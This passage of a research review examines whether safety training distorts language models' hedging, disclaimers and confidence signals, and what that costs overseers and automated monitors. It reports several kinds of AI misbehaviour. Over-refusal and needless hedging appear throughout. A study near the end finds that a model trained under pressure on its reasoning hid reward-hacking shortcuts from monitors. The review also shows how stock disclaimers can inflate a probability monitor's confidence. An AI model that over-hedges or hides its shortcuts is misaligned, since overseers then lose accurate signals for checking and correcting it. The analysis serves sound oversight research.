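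Kim and Kim provide more direct evidence about training, because they changed the safety examples instead of steering a finished model. They found that models refuse fewer harmless prompts after training on the reasons for refusing without the stock refusal sentence. This would be expected if the stock sentence trains the shared machinery and the reasons train the detector for danger. But the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, so the result may not extend to trivia questions.

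Researchers could test this directly by recording the internal states of a safety-tuned model and a neutrally tuned copy on trivia questions, then measuring how far safety tuning shifted those states along the shared direction. If the shared machinery explains the extra abstentions, the shift should be largest on the questions the model newly declines, and reversing it should restore the model's original answers.

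## Whether hedging words in ordinary answers still signal doubt

If safety training makes models hesitant in general, hedging words should become more common in all kinds of answers. But those words may not express doubt about the answer.

### Four kinds of cautious language

Suppose a user writes that aspirin first went on sale in 1889 and asks whether to take it daily. A chatbot replies: "I might suggest one small correction. Aspirin probably went on sale in 1899. Some doctors think that older adults benefit from a daily dose, although others disagree. I'm not a doctor, so you may want to ask yours first."

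A program that counts "might", "probably", "think", "although" and "may" as hedges would find five, but only "probably" expresses doubt about a fact. "Might" politely softens a correction to the user's date, even though the model could assign that correction a probability near 1. "Think" and "although" balance opinions, and "may" belongs to a safety disclaimer.

If safety training had added that disclaimer and removed "probably", the count would have stayed the same, even though the only word expressing doubt about a fact was gone.

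The four kinds of hedge overlap. "Others disagree" can be a fair description of unsettled evidence, and a model may recommend a doctor because it doesn't know the user's medical history. To classify a hedge, a researcher has to work out what it is about, and can rarely do that from a single word.

### How researchers count hedges

The simplest method is to count words from a list. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this to study how models explain their verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas. They counted confident words such as "clearly", subtracted uncertain ones such as "perhaps", and reported the result per 100 words. Their short list includes only words that reliably express a stance in their texts. The rubric in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) is much broader and also counts "often", "typically" and "approximately". A model can use these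 words without any doubt, for example when it is completely sure that adult cats typically have 30 teeth.

Simple word matching gets negated phrases backwards, counting "there is no doubt" as doubt and "I'm not certain" as certainty. A program can ignore any listed word that closely follows "no" or "not", but it will then treat "I'm not certain" as neutral.

Words such as "although" and "but" mark a contrast, which need not involve doubt. "Canberra is smaller than Sydney, but it is the capital" is a confident statement. In Fafuła's comparison of models with and without refusal, counting such words as hedges changed the result for Gemma from a fall in hedging to a rise.

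A classifier trained on sentences that people have labelled can use context to distinguish "it may rain" from "you may leave". However, Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, notes that hedge detection depends heavily on the subject area and that much of the work has used scientific papers. A classifier trained on such papers could easily misread a chatbot's stock disclaimers.

Researchers can also give a language model a definition and ask it to judge each answer. A model judge can handle negation and separate the four kinds of caution, but its verdicts on borderline cases may change easily. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine models as judges on several tasks, including deciding whether political answers hedged. Repeating a question or making a trivial change to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the judge. But the judges reversed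 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging when told over ten turns that other reviewers disagreed. The lower figures are more relevant to ordinary studies, where nobody argues with the judge, but the reversals suggest that judges have little basis for many of their verdicts on hard cases.

People find the task difficult too. In *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two raters classified answers as hedged, qualified or assertive. Their agreement was at first only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed on every answer that both had rated. But agreement doesn't show that the definitions are good. They put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement, so an answer containing "likely" could count as unhedged.

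### Uncertainty words and internal confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. If it said "perhaps" only when it would give the same answer about half the time, readers could learn what the word meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families for this kind of consistency.

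They gave the models questions from 11 datasets, with instructions to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence. They then sampled more answers to each question and had a model judge check how many contradicted the original sentence. The model's confidence in a sentence is the share of new answers that did not contradict it. For each phrase $E$, they averaged the confidence of the $S$ sentences that contained it:

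$$\mathrm{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\mathrm{conf}(s_i)$$

MIC stands for marker internal confidence. If "perhaps" appeared in two sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, its MIC would be 0.7. Liu and Cohan also calculated a MIC for sentences with no hedge.

The phrases had fairly stable meanings within a dataset. A phrase's MIC predicted the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. The phrases also differed little in MIC within a dataset, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of the mean.

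The order of the phrases seemed more consistent. Liu and Cohan ranked them by MIC in each dataset and correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning the same order everywhere. Eleven of the 13 models scored at least 0.68. But for most models, much of this consistency came from the unhedged sentences:

| Model | Rank correlation, unhedged sentences included | Hedging phrases only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
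| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Whether a model hedges at all is a fairly consistent sign of its confidence, but its choice between "probably" and "possibly" is usually a much weaker sign.

These figures may understate the differences between phrases. Preference training can make a model repeat the same answer, which would give every phrase a high MIC. Liu and Cohan found that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, but most values could still have been near 1. They tested only models trained with RLHF, so the study can't show whether training weakened the link between words and confidence. Because the prompt told the models to hedge when uncertain, the results may not apply to ordinary answers.

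### Hedges and mistakes

A reader usually cares less about a model's internal confidence than about whether its answer is right. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, tested whether the number of hedge words in a reply could show when a model should have abstained. They compared Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. These are the AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance:

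| What the hedge count had to identify | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Wrong answers, SciQA (science) | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Wrong answers, CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Wrong answers, StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Wrong answers, GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Unanswerable questions, SelfAware | 0.69 | 0.75 |

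On wrong answers, the average was 0.54 before RLHF and 0.53 after, both close to chance, although the models had better information available. A measure based on how much the meaning varied across repeated answers reached 0.78 on TriviaQA before RLHF and 0.85 after.

Hedge counts worked better for questions with no answer, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, and better still after RLHF. A cut-off on the number of hedge words caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable ones. Reply length may explain part of the improvement, because Tomani and colleagues counted total hedge words and longer replies have room for more.

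Two years later, hedges were still a weak sign of ordinary mistakes. Sadi and colleagues gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt included no instruction to express uncertainty.

The models got about 44% of the questions they attempted wrong. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was a useful warning, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time. Unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time, only slightly less often than answers overall. Hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

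When the question left out its subject, about a third of the models' responses were requests for clarification or refusals to answer. Most of the rest were guesses, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind them. Hedging appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

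### Hesitation as a style

Models can also sound hesitant without casting doubt on any particular claim. Bakhshi distinguishes genuine markers, such as "some studies suggest", from performed hesitancy, such as remarks that a subject is complex. He compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in the models' essays as in the human ones.

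The models also used more of some rhetorical devices, such as grouping items in threes, which they did nearly twice as often as the experts. They scored significantly higher than either human group on Bakhshi's measure of how far rhetoric exceeds signs of evidence.

This measure compares features of the text and doesn't check whether the evidence supports the claims. The comparison of hesitancy is also flawed because the prompt told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers had no such instruction. If a model adds a paragraph about complexity to follow that instruction, the paragraph is still empty hesitation, but the model might not have written it unprompted. Bakhshi didn't compare models before and after training, so the cause of the hesitation is unclear.

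*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* compares hedging before and after preference training in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. After DPO on pairs of answers that another model had rated, the number of hedges across three tests rose from 1,874 to 4,263, and the share of replies with at least one hedge rose in every test. So preference training can add hedges, even though some reward models penalize them.

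*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes the rise in hedging to the judge model's style. That is plausible, but the training was meant to reduce false descriptions, so some of the new hedges may have been warranted. To find out, one would have to check whether the claims with new hedges were wrong more often than those without, not just count the hedges.

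### Does caution stay with sensitive subjects?

In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether people of 205 national and ethnic identities should have rights set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They defined hedging as mentioning an opposing view, so a model could hedge without being uncertain about any fact.

Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the identities and Claude Sonnet 4 for 2.4%. The researchers asked about each identity 23 times, so the rates per answer were much lower. No model hedged on freedom from slavery or torture, and on average the models hedged most on the right to take part in elections. Adding "given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model. In four of the seven models, hedging also depended significantly on the identity in the question. Even within one subject, this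 kind of caution varied with how politically contested the question was.

Medical disclaimers also depend on the subject. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 medical questions to successive generations of models and counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included one in 80.7% of answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions. Its overall rate was 26.3%, compared with an average of 0.97% for 2025 models.

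Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, so the steep decline they found may overstate the drop in caution. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* counted referrals as well as disclaimers and found at least one of the two in 99% of responses. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models on questions about back pain. On average, the models included health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer and in none of their answers about images.

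The figures for images are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the later average appears to leave out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its responses, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that its rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% to zero during 2024. One kind of disclaimer has probably become rarer on text questions, but the evidence doesn't establish a general decline in medical caution.

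Disclaimers may not help readers identify bad answers either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear correlation, across ten invented eye emergencies, between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

Testing whether this caution spreads would require looking for the same phrases in answers on neutral subjects, which none of these studies of human rights and medicine did. Javed and colleagues asked one model for capital cities, but only to check whether their attempts to reduce its bias had damaged its factual recall. *The Alignment Veto* compares sensitive survey questions with others, but it counts refusals, not hedges. Instruction-tuned models refused the sensitive questions more often than the others. Several base and supervised fine-tuned models also often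 failed to answer the sensitive questions, but no more often than the other questions.

Sadi and colleagues come closest to providing a neutral control for cautious language. Their models added a safety caveat to 90.8% of answers to harmless questions about dangers, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia, but hedged only about 17% of their answers to the factual questions. This fits the idea that safety language appears mostly in answers about safety. However, the raters didn't look for caveats in the factual answers or for hedges in the safety ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

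### Information, noise or style

Extra hedging adds information if it falls mainly on wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right and 100 wrong, and training then changes its hedging in one of three ways:

| | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.60 |
| New hedges mostly on wrong answers | 60 | 15 | 80% | 0.73 |
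| New hedges on a random half of the unhedged answers | 65 | 55 | 54% | 0.55 |
| Same answers hedged, with twice as many words | 30 | 10 | 75% | 0.60 |

The second row adds information, the third adds noise, and the fourth changes only the style. Hedge counts rise in all three cases, so a study that reports only a count can't distinguish between them.

Of the studies here, only Tomani and colleagues' measured how informative hedges were before and after post-training. Llama 2's hedging became somewhat more informative about whether a question had an answer, but not about whether an ordinary answer was right. Much of the other caution that researchers have counted seems to be stylistic, since it depends more on the subject or the prompt than on the chance of a mistake. How much of this comes from harmlessness training is unknown, because Llama 2's post-training combined safety data with much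 else.

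## Whether overseers become worse at judging reliability

An overseer, whether a person or an automated monitor, can accept a model's answer, check it against another source, or reject it. Checking takes time, so most overseers check only the answers that look doubtful, judging by hedges, stated percentages or token probabilities. If the model abstains, the overseer has no answer to check and has to find one without the model.

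### What distorted hedging costs

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. The overseer checks every hedged answer, accepts all the others, and finds every mistake in the answers it checks. Three versions of the model give the same answers but hedge differently:

| Hedging | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Share of hedged answers that are wrong | Share of unhedged answers that are wrong | Errors accepted |
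|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 150 | 80 | 65% | 6.5% | 50 |
| Generally cautious | 180 | 480 | 27% | 5.9% | 20 |
| Overconfident | 30 | 10 | 75% | 17.7% | 170 |

With the cautious model, the overseer has to check 660 answers instead of 230. The 430 extra checks catch 30 more errors, or one for every 14 checks. Checking 430 of the informative model's unhedged answers at random would have caught about 28, so the extra hedges are hardly better than chance at identifying errors.

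With the overconfident model, the overseer checks only 40 answers and accepts 170 errors. Yet 75% of the model's hedges are on wrong answers, the highest share of the three models. A developer who tracked only that share would think the model had improved.

Which model is cheapest to oversee depends on how much an accepted error costs. If it costs $L$ times as much as a check, then

$$\text{total cost} = \text{answers checked} + L \times \text{errors accepted}$$

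At $L = 10$, the totals are 730 for the informative model, 860 for the cautious one and 1,740 for the overconfident one. Checking every answer gives a total of 1,000, so an overseer of the overconfident model would do better to ignore its hedges and check everything. The cautious model has the lowest total only when $L$ is between about 14 and 17. Below that range the informative model's total is lowest, and above it checking every answer gives the lowest total.

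The calculation assumes that the overseer has time for 660 checks. If they have time for only 230 and pick them at random from the cautious model's hedged answers, they will catch about 63 errors and miss 137. With the informative model, they would have missed only 50. Over-hedging therefore adds to the overseer's work or, if they don't have time for the extra checks, causes them to miss more errors.

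A uniform shift in confidence does much less harm. If training raises every stated percentage by 10 points, an overseer who used to check answers below 80% can check those below 90% and pick out the same ones. The overseer has to know the size of the shift to make this correction. It also fails for answers that have reached 100%, and it can't be applied to hedges that are either present or absent, because they have no scale to adjust.

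An overseer can measure a shift by checking a random sample of answers. Among 100 unhedged answers, the overseer would expect six or seven errors from the informative model and about 18 from the overconfident one. That difference is usually enough to tell the models apart, as long as someone can establish the right answers.

### How people read confident and hesitant wording

Experiments suggest that people use hedges to decide what to check. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game about capital cities with the help of an imaginary AI called Marvin. In the first version, 25 people saw each question and only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin for nearly 90% of the emphatic openings and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones.

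They also relied on nearly 90% of plain openings, so a model only has to stop hedging to sound sure.

In three further versions, each with 25 new players, players saw Marvin's whole answer and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. When Marvin hedged its wrong answers and sounded sure of its right ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time.

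In the overconfident version, Marvin worded five wrong answers emphatically during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the 30 rounds that followed, although Marvin's wording was reliable by then. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five right answers during the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly 66% of the time in those rounds, but 98% afterwards.

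People may therefore recover from a hesitant model more easily than from an overconfident one. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Marvin also became reliable in the later rounds of both versions, so the experiment doesn't show how well people cope with a model that stays hesitant.

Real models rarely use such clear signals. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches its users. They asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right after reading its explanation, and compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, based on token probabilities. These are the AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance:

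| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models had much better information. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People may have overestimated accuracy partly because they expected an ordinary mix of easier questions.

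In a second experiment, the team varied the wording and length of the explanations. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, as intended. Longer explanations raised their confidence without making them any better at spotting mistakes. If safety training makes replies longer, it could make them more convincing. However, the extra text in this experiment explained the answer, and a safety caveat might have the opposite effect.

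Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by using only the ratings for explanations where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model. When they overruled it, their answers were right 33% of the time and the model's were right 39% of the time. Better hedging shows an overseer which answers to doubt, but the overseer still needs a way to check them.

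The wording of a hedge may also matter. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Kim and colleagues with 404 participants. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to agree with the system and improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker, statistically non-significant effects. If training changed how a model phrases its hedges, they could therefore become less effective as warnings even if the model hedged as often as before.

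Chen and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on only Classical Chinese texts. It used phrases of ignorance in 8.3% of replies to familiar kinds of question and 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. The likely reason is that officials in the texts often professed ignorance out of modesty before giving a detailed answer. The researchers call this result suggestive because all the measurements came from one training run. If it holds, anyone who checked that model's hedged answers would have spent most of their effort on familiar questions, when the unfamiliar ones needed more checking.

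### Wrong advice and missing feedback

An overseer can also decline to judge when the evidence is poor. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do so. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could answer "I don't know" to any of them. Some could also consult a language model, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all of these questions wrong.

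In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In the second, they declined 44% without it and 3% with it. In the last experiment, when the advice appeared automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

The advice also made their answers worse. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, ratings averaged 30 among those without the AI and 76 among those with it.

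Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In one experiment, they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before each question. Those with access to the AI asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment, and declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%. But people without the AI declined 41% of the time under the same payments.

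A model that guesses when it should abstain may therefore make its users less willing to admit ignorance. The experiments can't show whether hedged advice would have prevented this, because Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary how confident the advice sounded. They also used only six questions on one unusual subject, and advice that was almost always wrong.

People might become more careful after an AI assistant makes repeated mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half of the time, or never.

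When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the right assistant persuaded participants 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. The researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive without feedback. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

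The assistant always argued for its assigned answer, so the experiment tested how people learn about accuracy, not how they read hedges. The result still matters for correcting any distortion, because an overseer who never learns which answers were right can't discover that a model's "probably" has come to mean less than it used to. The questions were also hard. A separate group who answered without help averaged 47% accuracy, so participants could seldom rely on their own knowledge.

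### Model judges and hedged answers

Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect the marks. The researchers took answers to factual questions and made versions with a hedge, with an emphatic phrase and with neither. Five judge models, including GPT-4o, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The judges had a reference answer for comparison, so the hedge should have made no difference.

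The results for two of the judges, on 1,000 answers from GPT-4, were as follows:

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

Hedging halved the share of right answers that the smaller judge accepted. It also made that judge reject far more wrong answers, so the judge mostly became stricter and lost only some of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The larger judge changed much less.

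The effect on a model's overall score can still be large. About 84% of these answers were right, but the smaller judge's verdicts imply an accuracy of 88% for the plain versions and 42% for hedged versions with the same content. The larger judge's verdicts imply 85% and 81%. If harmlessness training made a model hedge more, a study that used a weak judge could therefore wrongly report that the model had lost knowledge.

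Some hedges were easy to mistake for refusals. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gave a name. Human judges marked the answers for correctness, regardless of the hedges.

The bias also affected comparisons between models. When the researchers added hedges to a stronger model's answers, more than 30% of the judges' preferences switched to a weaker model. A developer who uses such comparisons to choose training recipes would tend to select models that don't tell users when they are unsure. Some reward models also give hedged answers lower scores, so the same bias can enter during both training and evaluation. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and the bias was smaller in larger models, so the strongest current models may be much less biased.

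### Monitors that look behind the wording

An automated monitor with access to the network's probabilities can flag answers the model gave a low probability, instead of relying on hedges. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested whether such probabilities predict correctness in Llama and Mistral models. On multiple-choice questions they found, as Plaut and colleagues did, that the probability of the chosen letter helped predict correctness, especially in better models. When the models wrote out their answers, a measure based on the average probability per token was generally not predictive, even in the better models.

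If training inflates all the probabilities uniformly, a higher threshold again corrects for it. The monitor fails when training makes some wrong answers more probable than right ones, or when nearly all the probabilities are so close to 1 that no threshold separates them usefully.

Stock phrases can mislead such a monitor too. Suppose an answer has five tokens with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.5. Safety training then adds a standard disclaimer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The average over the whole reply becomes

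$$\left(0.5^{5} \times 0.99^{20}\right)^{1/25} \approx 0.86$$

The reply sounds more cautious to a person, but the monitor's estimate of its confidence rises from 50% to 86%. A monitor can avoid this by scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, but it first has to identify them.

Another kind of monitor measures how often repeated answers to the same question agree. Adding the same disclaimer to every reply shouldn't affect it, but it takes a lot of compute. Kapoor and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used a second model to compare their meanings, which takes 45 comparisons if every pair needs one. The method is useless at a temperature of zero because the model gives the same answer every time. Post-training that reduces the variety of answers causes a similar problem at ordinary temperatures.

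Refusals can also distort the agreement this monitor measures. If a model replies "tungsten" six times and "I can't help with that" four times, agreement is 60% if the monitor counts the refusals and 100% if it leaves them out. If the model refuses all ten times, a monitor that counts refusals as matching answers will report perfect agreement. General hesitancy can therefore raise or lower the score unless the monitor handles refusals separately.

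A monitor can also learn from graded examples. Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether an answer was right, and found that 1,000 graded answers were enough to outperform methods that only prompt or sample the model. For written-out answers, they had to adjust the network itself, because a small classifier on its existing internal state was not enough. Capable models could also learn to predict other models' mistakes, so one model can monitor another. But if further safety training changes which questions a model gets wrong, a monitor trained on its old answers may become unreliable, and the developer would need to test it again on new ones.

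Errors in confidence matter more when no person reads the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe systems in which several models work in sequence, and confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. Suppose a task has five steps, and the model reports 95% confidence in each but is right only 85% of the time. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the reported figures imply a 77% chance that the whole task succeeds, while the real chance is 44%. By the same calculation, an overcautious system that stops unnecessarily at 20% of steps will interrupt about two thirds of five-step tasks.

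Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and training can make that text less informative as well. Google studied this in a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with taking shortcuts to earn reward became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline. This was not harmlessness training, and the reasoning disclosed conduct rather than doubt about facts,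 but the training did make the model's reports less complete without reducing the behaviour they were supposed to reveal.

### Does harmlessness training itself make oversight worse?

No published study appears to have shown that harmlessness training makes overseers worse at judging a model's reliability. Nobody seems to have given overseers answers from a safety-trained model and from a neutrally trained copy, then compared the overseers' decisions.

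The trivia results of Son and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Suppose an overseer accepts every answer the model gives and looks up the questions it declines. For every 1,000 TriviaQA questions, safety tuning would have had these effects:

| Model | Extra questions to look up | Fewer wrong answers accepted | Fewer wrong answers if the same number of lookups were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 151 | 6 | 36 |
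| Qwen2.5 7B | 155 | 97 | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 297 | 70 | 66 |

The last column shows what the overseer would have gained by keeping the original model and looking up the same number of its answers at random. Llama's overseer would have been much better off with random lookups. Gemma's would have gained about as much either way. Qwen's was better off with the safety-tuned model, because the extra refusals more often replaced wrong answers.

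Safety tuning may therefore make an overseer's work easier or harder, depending on the model. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the experiment behind it, and the most serious is that there was no neutrally trained copy of the model for comparison. The estimate also leaves out hedges and stated confidence, which Son and colleagues did not measure, and assumes that the overseer trusts every answer the model gives.

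To test this directly, researchers could give overseers answers from both copies and a fixed number of checks, then count the errors the overseers accept. Only some overseers should get feedback, because the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that people can adjust to a model's reliability only if they find out when it was wrong.
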